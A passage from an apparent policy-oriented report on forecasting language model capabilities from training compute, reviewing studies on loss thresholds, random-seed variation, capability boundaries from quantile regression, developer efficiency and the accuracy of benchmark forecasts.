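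A loss threshold would be very useful to an inspector who knew it in advance. If a skill appears once the loss falls below a threshold η, the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) gives the effective compute at which this happens:

C* = (A/(η − E))^(1/α)

But this calculation is sensitive to errors when the exponent is small. With α = 0.05, the fraction is raised to the power of 20. If the inspector's guess for the threshold's reducible loss, η − E, is 5% too low, the skill appears at 36% of the predicted compute. If the guess is 10% too low, it appears at 12%. The inspector also has little to base a guess on until some model has crossed the threshold. Du and colleagues do not guarantee that further thresholds exist at lower losses, and their figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

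### Chance in training

A training run begins with random weights and processes its data in a random order. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so their results cannot separate the effect of scale from that of chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, separated the two by training hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seed.

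In their main experiment, the researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Networks with at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead, split into two groups. Some had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and relatively few lay in between. The share that succeeded rose with size.

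Variation between random seeds can make steady progress look like a jump. The share of successful networks and the average accuracy over all seeds rose gradually with size, but the most common result flipped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trains one network per size will probably see something like the most common result. Depending on the seeds, the curve can look smooth or jump, although the underlying probabilities are the same.

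For example, suppose that 10%, 30% and 60% of runs acquire a skill at three successive sizes. An inspector who tests one run at each size has a 25% chance of seeing three failures in a row, even if 90% of runs at the next size succeed.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had created the two groups. They rescored each sum by its highest loss on any single digit, which is a continuous measure, and the results still clustered. The split is therefore real in these networks, even though this kind of rescoring had removed the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic.

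They next tried real language models. Training these repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a public model family from Alibaba, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the data was MMLU questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better on the same mixture.

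This result is weakened by the fact that guessing gives 25%. The main difference between the groups was that one had learned to reply with a valid letter and the other had not. The models also started from the same pretrained network, so their differences may not match those between separate pretraining runs. Still, the split remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so someone who knew only that loss could not have sorted the models into the two groups.

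An experiment on grammar shows how runs can diverge so sharply. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog has barked" into "Has the dog barked?" Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one both fit every question example in the training data, so networks that learn either rule can do equally well on those examples. The rules give different results for "The dog that hasn't eaten has barked", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. At six layers, most of the 80 networks in one setting learned the correct rule and scored 100% on such sentences, while some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

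More scale doesn't always help. In a counting task, widening the networks over a certain range lowered their average accuracy because fewer runs found a method that worked on long sequences. The runs that did find one kept improving as width increased. A larger model could therefore be less likely to have a skill, but better at it when it does.

### How a skill switches on inside a network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and saved versions from throughout training. On a few simple tasks, when the finished model's most likely next token was correct, they searched the saved versions for the point at which the model first got it right.

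In one task, copying, the model is given a list running from 1 to 9, then the same list again up to 8, and has to supply the final 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. In the example that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model.

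The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head spreads a fixed total of weight over the tokens so far and collects information from them in proportion. Copying needs two kinds of head to work together:

1. One head learns to put its weight on the token immediately before the current one. The position of the first 9 then carries the information that an 8 came before it.
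2. When the model reaches the second 8, another head looks for an earlier position that carries this information. It finds the first 9 and puts its weight there.
3. The second head passes on the token it has found, and 9 becomes the model's most likely prediction.

Neither head is useful without the other, because the second does its matching with information from the first. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and afterwards both patterns were clearly visible.

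To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved version that could not do the task and forced some of its heads to use the attention weights of the next version, which could, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version already had nearly everything it needed for the task and failed mainly because its heads attended to the wrong parts of the input.

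Artificial tasks helped explain why such patterns take so long to form. In one, the network receives 16 random bits and must predict further bits. Each further bit depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are ones. Two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so a head that attends to only some of the right positions predicts no better. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the network found another set of three. With 32 input bits, the networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the easiest patterns. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right positions, networks learned the 16-bit task almost at once.

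Adding attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head gives the network a separate chance to find a useful pattern. This would explain why larger models learn skills earlier and more reliably, and why luck matters most when a model is barely large enough to learn a skill.

This account also fits a smooth overall loss. Predicting pretraining text takes a huge number of small skills, and if models learn each one suddenly but at different times, the total loss still falls smoothly. An inspector watching it would see steady progress while the model still lacked the skill that mattered.

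However, some of the Pythia models may have made progress that would show up in the loss but not in the graphs of their probabilities. A probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a linear scale, although the loss on that token has halved. The artificial tasks are stronger evidence of a true plateau because the loss itself stayed flat, but the researchers chose tasks in which finding the right positions is nearly the whole difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

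### Uncertainty that better knowledge cannot remove

If these results carry over to dangerous skills, two runs with the same compute and efficiency can produce one model with a skill and one without it. Learning more about the recipe would reduce the inspector's uncertainty only up to a point. If 70% of runs with a given recipe acquire the skill, nobody, including the developer, can make a better forecast before training than a 70% chance. To do better, the inspector would have to repeat the run with the same seed, using as much compute as the original, or test the finished model.

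Forecasters may still be able to predict the probability that a model acquires a skill. The average over seeds changed smoothly in most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so training small models of increasing size, with many seeds at each size, could in principle show how that probability grows. But this would take many runs. If 5% of runs acquire a skill, an inspector needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. And a rival usually releases one model, which either has the skill or doesn't, so a safe upper bound has to allow for the chance that it does (see "How far the safe upper bound lies above the central estimate").

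A second reply is that a broad skill may depend on so many small ones that random differences between training runs average out. Suppose a test score is the average of 100 separate small skills, each with an even chance of being present. If the skills are independent, the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, compared with 50 for a single skill. But if each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16 points, and adding more skills hardly reduces it.

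*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had already reported broad tests on the same family of ten-seed Pythia runs, which allows a direct comparison. Average accuracy was very similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 models stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. On individual questions, however, agreement between models that differed only in seed was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so models with nearly equal scores still answered many questions differently. These results support using broad indices to measure general capability, but they give less support for using them to judge whether a model can carry out one particular attack.

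The most serious objection is that nearly all this evidence comes from small models. In the largest relevant test, Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The table gives the models' final scores in percent and the standard deviation across the ten models in percentage points.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
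|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 70.1 | 0.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.9 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 39.7 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25.9 | 0.5 |

The ten models show no sign of splitting into two groups, which counts against the idea that luck has large effects on ordinary benchmarks at this size. Relative to their averages, scores on programming and mathematics varied the most, by about an eighth or more, though the programming test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems. However, all ten models were guessing on the letter version of MMLU, so their scores could not have shown which of them were close to the jump. And if one run in twenty turned out very differently, a set of ten runs would include no such run 60% of the time.

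Other studies differ on how much benchmark scores vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the order of the data fixed, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by at most 0.5 points in their average over many tests, and by 1.6 points on a grammar test. Loss varies much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 between 300-million-parameter models.

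Researchers may also be able to predict when a skill will appear. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, will form, based on the batch size and the length of the text the model sees at once. The timing hardly varied between three random seeds. Some basic mechanisms seem to form at predictable times, even if particular skills that use them do not.

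*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses a warning signal during training to predict when a skill will emerge, separately for each seed. Across 80 runs, the signal appeared after about 84% of the time it took for the skill to emerge. In blind tests on new settings, the prediction intervals contained the true time in 24 of 25 runs. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can see a jump coming. But the method requires monitoring the run from inside, as a developer can, so it is unavailable to an inspector who knows only training compute and efficiency.

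Nobody has published a test of seed differences at frontier scale. Each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 11,000 times larger. Scale should make any given skill more reliable, so the random seed presumably no longer determines whether a frontier model can copy a list, as it can for a tiny network. It is unknown whether the seed still affects the hardest tasks that a frontier model can only just do, which is where a newly dangerous skill would first appear. Reinforcement learning after pretraining may add more variation between seeds. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL systems learning Atari games gave very different results when only the seed changed.

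## The case that only the upper edge of capability can be estimated

If chance and post-training can give two models with the same compute very different scores, an inspector may do better to estimate how high such models can score than to predict a single model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each benchmark, they estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They wrote for developers who want to know what accuracy a competent team could get from a compute budget, but the boundary also looks much like the safe upper bound that an inspector needs.

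### Fitting a curve to the top of the scores

A graph can show each model as a dot, placed by its compute and its score. Ordinary regression fits a curve through the middle of the dots, while quantile regression fits one at whatever height the analyst chooses, such as with 98% of the dots below it.

The method works by penalizing misses unequally. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve at that model's compute, the penalty, called the pinball loss, is

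ρ(r) = max(τ·r, (τ − 1)·r)

where τ is the chosen quantile, here 0.98. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty, and a model one point below adds only 0.02. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and five of them lie above the curve. Raising the curve by one point saves 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and costs 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the fitting program raises it. Once only two models lie above, the saving and the cost are both 1.96, and the curve stays where it is.

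Zhang and colleagues give the curve an S-shape:

q(z) = y0 + L·σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1. The boundary starts at a floor y0 and rises by L to a ceiling of at most 1, while a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. β cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. A more flexible rising curve did not predict later models any better.

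They chose the 98th percentile over the best score because the best score depends on how many models people train. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, even with the same compute. A single freak result can also determine the maximum. One fine-tuned model with a billion parameters and "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 0.83 on a reasoning test and 0.48 on competition mathematics. The next-best models built on the same pretrained network scored 0.36 and 0.08.

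Zhang and colleagues did not investigate that model, though training on the test questions would be an obvious explanation. A developer planning a budget can safely ignore such a result, but an inspector has more reason to look into it, because a real breakthrough by one developer would look the same at first.

### What 10^24 FLOP can buy

Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used existing results for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,000 more, covering 2022 to 2026. They estimated each model's compute from its number of parameters and pretraining tokens. This is the usual method, but it leaves out post-training.

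The table gives the boundary for models trained with 10^24 FLOP and the median from the same method (τ = 0.5). The last column gives the share of models that scored above a boundary fitted to data from the period before their release. This share should be 2%.

| Benchmark | Median | Boundary | Later models above the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying format instructions) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 2.6% |
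| BBH (hard reasoning and language tasks) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.8% |
| MATH Level 5 (school competition problems) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 4.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.4% |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge, ten options) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.6% |

How much an inspector learns from compute depends heavily on the skill. The boundary lies 11 points above the median on GPQA and 33 points above it on MATH Level 5. Post-training accounts for much of this difference. At fixed pretraining compute, it raised scores a great deal on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and far less on the other four tests.

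### Boundaries that hold and boundaries that move

To check whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed less than 2 percentage points from the intended 98%.

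That result is easier to achieve than it sounds, because even a boundary set far too high can have an error of at most 2 points, which happens when no later model exceeds it and coverage is 100%. The four stable boundaries erred on the high side, with fewer than 1% of later models above them. An inspector would prefer errors in that direction, but a low coverage error does not show that a boundary is tight enough to be useful.

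On MATH Level 5, too many later models exceeded the boundary in all three comparisons. Averaged over different ranges of compute, the shares were about 7%, 3% and 5%. On IFEval, nearly 9% exceeded the boundary in the first comparison, but almost none did by the third.

In a separate fit based on parameter count and release date, the mathematics boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 0.03 at the earliest date in the data to 0.94 at the latest. The MMLU-Pro boundary rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Some of this rise may come from longer pretraining, since the fit holds parameter count constant but not compute. An inspector using an old boundary could still be badly wrong. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the mathematics boundary for that much compute, fitted to leaderboard models up to March 2025, is only 0.54, compared with 0.94 in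 the separate fit.

Leaked test questions could have inflated the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 90 models with scores on both MATH-500, an older test, and AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. Models released after the competition, which could have trained on its questions, scored slightly higher on it than their MATH-500 results predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This makes large-scale leakage of AIME questions less likely, but it can't rule out leakage of the MATH-500 questions, which every model could have seen.

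According to Hugging Face's test settings, the model chooses among fixed options on all four stable tests, but writes its own answer on IFEval and MATH Level 5, the two whose boundaries moved. With only six tests this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that better post-training helps more when a model can work through a problem in writing. A cyberattack requires long stretches of self-directed work, so its boundary would more likely move, as the one for mathematics did.

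Even a stable boundary applies only to the test settings used to estimate it. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores 79.1% on MMLU-Pro. The latest boundary for models three times that size was 52%. Qwen used its own test settings, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but an attacker would also choose whatever settings work best.

Far fewer results are available to fit for closed frontier models with known or estimated compute. The boundary still rose clearly with compute on a hard subset of GPQA, but Zhang and colleagues found no gain from additional compute on MATH Level 5 or on practice questions for the AIME competition. On those two tests, an inspector could have inferred almost nothing about a frontier model's likely score from its compute.

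### One dimension that rises with compute

Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the six scores. This method replaces the scores with new numbers, called components, each a weighted combination of the old ones. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The first three captured about 95% of the variation. Only the first clearly rose with compute, while the upper boundaries of the other two were almost flat.

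The first component is roughly a model's general ability, and the others describe its particular strengths. A flat boundary for those strengths means that small models can be about as lopsided as large ones, not that specialized models are rare. Knowing the compute therefore does not help an inspector put an upper limit on how specialized a rival's model is.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* had found a similar structure in 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. The second component emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. But in this study, the lower components also generally rose with compute within individual families.

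Both results can be true. If one developer trains heavily on code and another hardly at all, each developer's models may get better at programming as compute grows, but start from such different levels that the trend disappears when an analyst pools them. The studies also differed, since Zhang and colleagues studied mostly post-trained models and had no programming test. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a single overall law described scaling less well than separate patterns for each skill, which varied between benchmarks and model families.

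This complicates the idea of known efficiency. In the observational study's equations, a model's abilities form a list of numbers S, and each family f has its own line for every number on the list:

S = θ_f·log(C) + ν_f

The slopes θ_f and starting levels ν_f are lists too, so a family can be very efficient at turning compute into general ability but mediocre at turning it into programming skill. An inspector who knows only a single efficiency multiplier, measured on a general index, knows something about the general-ability component and little about the others.

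The 95% figure also covers only differences that the six tests detect. None of the tests measures skill at cyberattacks, so models could differ greatly in that skill without changing the figure. The section "Whether dangerous skills follow general capability" discusses how closely such skills track general ability.

### Using the boundary as a safety bound

By construction, about one model in 50 should exceed even a perfectly fitted boundary. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often the inspector relies on the boundary. If an inspector sets one for each of six independent skills, a model has an 11% chance of exceeding at least one. The boundary also doesn't show how far above it the remaining 2% of models lie.

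The 2% figure applies to models like those in the sample. Most of the leaderboard models are fine-tuned versions of about two dozen widely used base models, and 633 of them come from Llama-3-8B. The data therefore show fairly well how high fine-tuning can push a familiar base model. But two dozen base models are too few to identify a one-in-50 case, so the data show much less about how a rival's base model, built from scratch, might differ.

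The leaderboard sample was also missing most of the best models. Epoch AI found that models with the top scores on GPQA's hard subset and on MATH Level 5 tended not to be downloadable. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 points on the GPQA subset and 29 on MATH Level 5. This gap shows that open models alone can give a misleading picture of what is attainable, but it doesn't prove that o1 was above the boundary for its compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The sample also stops at about 10^25 FLOP, so estimating the boundary for a 10^26 FLOP model would require extrapolating the curve to ten times as much compute.

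Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as what contemporary practice can reach, so a new training recipe, such as reinforcement learning on a scale that few leaderboard models received, could exceed it. Using more run-time compute is another way to exceed it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 25 times as much run-time compute. This substitution is limited because performance levels off after a certain number of tokens and larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks.

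A rival that wants a dangerous skill can select for it, so its best model is more likely to exceed a 98th percentile than one drawn at random from past models. If it trains 20 independent variants and keeps the best, the chance is 33%. It can also choose data and rewards to suit the skill. This objection is weaker for the six leaderboard tests, because many of the people who submitted models were already trying to score well. Hardly any of them were trying to build a model that could shut down a hospital network. A boundary for cyberattack fitted to the same models would therefore show how good models become at it when few people are aiming for that, and a determined rival's model could be far above it.

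Building such a boundary would also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues nearly reproduced the full boundaries with about 20% of the testing budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR, by carefully choosing which models to test. But an analyst still needs at least 50 models of similar compute to expect one above the 98th percentile. There are not that many frontier models, so a cyberattack boundary at that scale would depend much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed results.

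### What knowing the efficiency would repair

The boundaries use raw pretraining compute, so they mix efficient developers with inefficient ones. An inspector who knows a rival's efficiency might try to correct for this by reading the curve at the rival's effective compute. If the rival is eight times as efficient as the reference, that point is 0.9 units above its raw compute on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

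This counts some of the rival's efficiency twice, because many of the scores near the top already came from efficient developers. The resulting bound would probably be too high, which is safe but could make the inspector treat harmless models as dangerous. Refitting the boundary using every model's effective compute would be better. Scores should then vary less at each level of effective compute, and the bound could fall for an inefficient rival as well as rise for an efficient one.

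How much less they would scatter depends on what kind of efficiency the inspector knows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models, mostly from the same leaderboard. They attributed the variation in MMLU-Pro scores to four sources: training compute (32%), progress shared by the whole field (about 7%), the developer's own methods (14%), and whatever was specific to the individual model (47%).

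By this estimate, an inspector who knows a model's compute and then learns the developer's usual efficiency and the state of the field would cut the unexplained share of the variation from 68% to 47%. The typical error would shrink by only about a sixth, because it is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation.

Mertens and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and the field's progress. The model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient on MMLU-Pro as the one at the 10th. If the middle model scores 40% after correction for guessing, the models at the 10th and 90th percentiles would score roughly 26% and 56%. On MATH Level 5, the factor was 186. A developer's average efficiency is therefore a fairly poor guide to its next model, especially in a specialized skill.

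These factors probably overstate the uncertainty for a well-informed inspector. Mertens and colleagues assigned each developer one fixed efficiency from late 2022 to early 2025, so if a company improved faster than the field, its newer models appear as unusually efficient exceptions. The sample also mixes small and large models and relies on outside estimates of compute for many closed models. An inspector with a recent efficiency figure, measured on a model of similar size and purpose, should be able to estimate capability with less uncertainty than a factor of 41. But the study excluded models that reason at length before answering, and differences in reinforcement learning could widen the spread among those models.

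Known efficiency could also help correct an outdated boundary, if it covers the methods that moved the boundary. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between the earliest and latest periods in their data, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and by 11 on MATH Level 5. An efficiency figure based on pretraining loss would leave out the post-training improvements that raised the mathematics scores so much. Even a figure based on a general index would not show whether a rival had concentrated those improvements in the one skill the inspector is worried about.

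## How accurate forecasts of single benchmarks have been

A capability boundary describes many models, but an inspector would rather have a forecast for a single model. People who think skills improve smoothly with compute expect such forecasts to work once testers choose a good metric, while people who expect abrupt changes doubt it. There are hardly any forecasts of dangerous skills to check, but there are now enough forecasts of ordinary benchmarks to see how large the errors are and what a forecaster has to know to keep them small.

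### Why a score is harder to predict than the loss

Rylan Schaeffer, who had blamed harsh metrics for many apparent jumps, later found that a gentler metric solves only part of the problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities that produce them. A tester gets from the model's output to a mark in four steps:

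1. The tester reads off the log-likelihood of the right option. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that text, out of everything it could write.
2. Taking the exponential turns the log-likelihood into a probability.
3. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. The model gets the mark if the right option has the largest share.

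The first two steps involve only the right answer. From the third step on, the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives to a few particular wrong answers, and those probabilities can change erratically as models grow.

Suppose we ask three models which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. Each model was trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The probabilities in this example are invented.

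| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (right) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Oxygen | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Nitrogen | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Helium | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Right option's share | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer doubles at every step, so a forecaster could easily extrapolate it. But the middle model gets the question wrong because it has also learned to associate oxygen with plants, and it gives that option a higher probability. Its 40% on the right answer would have been enough if the other 60% had been split evenly among the three wrong options, at 20% each. On a question with four options, a model is always scored correct if it gives the right answer more than 50%, and never if it gives it less than 25%. Between those thresholds,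 the score depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

To measure how much each step matters, Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of public models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability across the options, and even fewer did when it was accuracy. The Brier score did no better than the share, so switching to a continuous metric is not enough to restore the correlation with compute. The metrics ranked in the same order in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary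 statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

These correlations are for single questions, and a test's total score can be fairly smooth even when many of its questions are erratic. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply average out, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change whether the answer is marked correct, depending on how close the options were in probability. That seems right for changes that affect many questions in the same way, such as a batch of training text that makes one kind of mistake more likely. Unrelated changes should mostly cancel, which is probably why many of the whole-test forecasts from Krajewski and colleagues and from the model ladder were still accurate to within a few points.

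The mechanism is also specific to multiple-choice tests. A model attacking a hospital network has no list of options, and its success rate is the total probability of all the actions that would work. Open-ended tasks are hard to forecast for a different reason. Small models nearly always fail them, and almost any curve fits two scores near zero. In an example from Van Adrichem and colleagues, an ordinary S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%. It scored 12%. When the researchers added scores from tests with hints, the forecast from the same two models missed by only 3 points.

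### How often there is a regular trend

A forecast from smaller models can only work if the scores follow some regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested its own models. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

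y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On some of the others, models got worse as their loss improved, or scores changed direction partway. Some tasks had a trend buried in noise, some had no visible trend, and some had a sudden steep rise.

The 39% could be higher or lower than the success rate of real forecasts. Tasks with a steep rise count as failures here, although an S-curve might have described them well. But fitting a curve to existing scores is much easier than predicting the score of a larger model, so real forecasts might have failed on some of the 18 "predictable" tasks. All 46 results also come from one team's experiments.

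More worrying for an inspector, a comparison between models can reverse when only the text used to measure their loss changes. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with equal loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with equal loss on program code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 very little, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to match a RedPajama model on code. An inspector who doesn't know what a rival trained on can't tell which way such a comparison is skewed.

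Small differences in testing matter too. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction as the loss improved in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. Both sets included models trained on C4, but they differed in architecture, question wording and number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues excluded another test, Social IQa, because a version of the testing software had a wrong answer key.

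Some of this irregularity may appear only because forecasters tuned their small models poorly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how the loss of models with 4 million to 268 million parameters depends on hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. Trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable scaling law for the loss, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. Fewer combinations work well for smaller models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

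Careful tuning also has limits. The same researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs on models of up to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged when extended to much larger models, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely between samples. This divergence is in the predicted loss alone and doesn't include any error from converting loss into a test score.

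### Better forecasts from watching the model

Two forecasting methods published in 2026 do considerably better, mainly because they use measurements of the target model itself during training. Patel and colleagues measure how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's solution, which requires the model's probabilities for each token of that solution. In their main forecasting test, they used saved versions from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a public model, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps.

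Over ten benchmarks, the new method's forecasts missed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss on web text and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training. The errors varied widely between tests. On HellaSwag the new method missed by 0.3 points and the loss by 9.4, but on ARC-Easy the new method missed by 4.9 points and the loss by 0.1. On five of the ten tests, one of the two simpler methods was closest, so a forecaster interested in a single test would not have known beforehand which method to trust.

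Patel and colleagues also tried to rank 18 finished models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. These models had different recipes, as a rival developer's would. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with only 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. This is good evidence that the right measurements can work across developers. However, the researchers used some of the models' known scores on other tests to learn how to combine the measures, and a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model can do a task. They have not tried the method on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, as it would in a cyberattack.

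In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores during training. The network predicts scores for the rest of a training run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. They trained the network on 144 public runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters, each scored repeatedly on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points on runs outside its training data, which included models with up to 12 billion parameters.

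The network also gives each forecast a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and these ranges contained it 77.6% of the time. When Hu and colleagues kept 13 of the tasks out of the network's training, it predicted scores on those tasks about as well as on the others. So it had learned something general about how scores develop that it could apply to new tasks.

The method still needs early scores on the test it forecasts. When Hu and colleagues gave the network only those scores, it kept about 90% of its advantage over a standard S-curve, and the token probabilities supplied the other 10%. The forecasts also cover only a fivefold increase in training, from the first fifth of a run to its end. All 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers, and on many of them a model scores above zero from the start by guessing. But an early version of a model that will later be capable of serious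 cyberattacks might fail at every attempt, and the network would then have only zeros to forecast from.

### What an outsider loses

The accurate forecasts from small models mostly come from people who could train those models on the same data as the target, and the methods of Patel and Hu need access to the target. An inspector who knows only compute and efficiency can't train such models and lacks that access. One of Hu and colleagues' comparisons comes close to this position. They fitted a standard S-curve for each task to their reference runs, then used it to predict the target model's scores from its true average loss at each point of training, without using any of the target's actual scores. They measured every model's loss on the same text and in the same units. An inspector who could convert effective compute into loss without error would have about the same information.

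The table compares this S-curve with two alternatives. One always predicts the average score from the reference runs and uses no information about the target. The other is the neural network, which uses the target's early scores. The figures are average errors, in percentage points, across all the types of target that Hu and colleagues tried.

| Test | Always guessing the average | S-curve given the true loss | Network given early scores |
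|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

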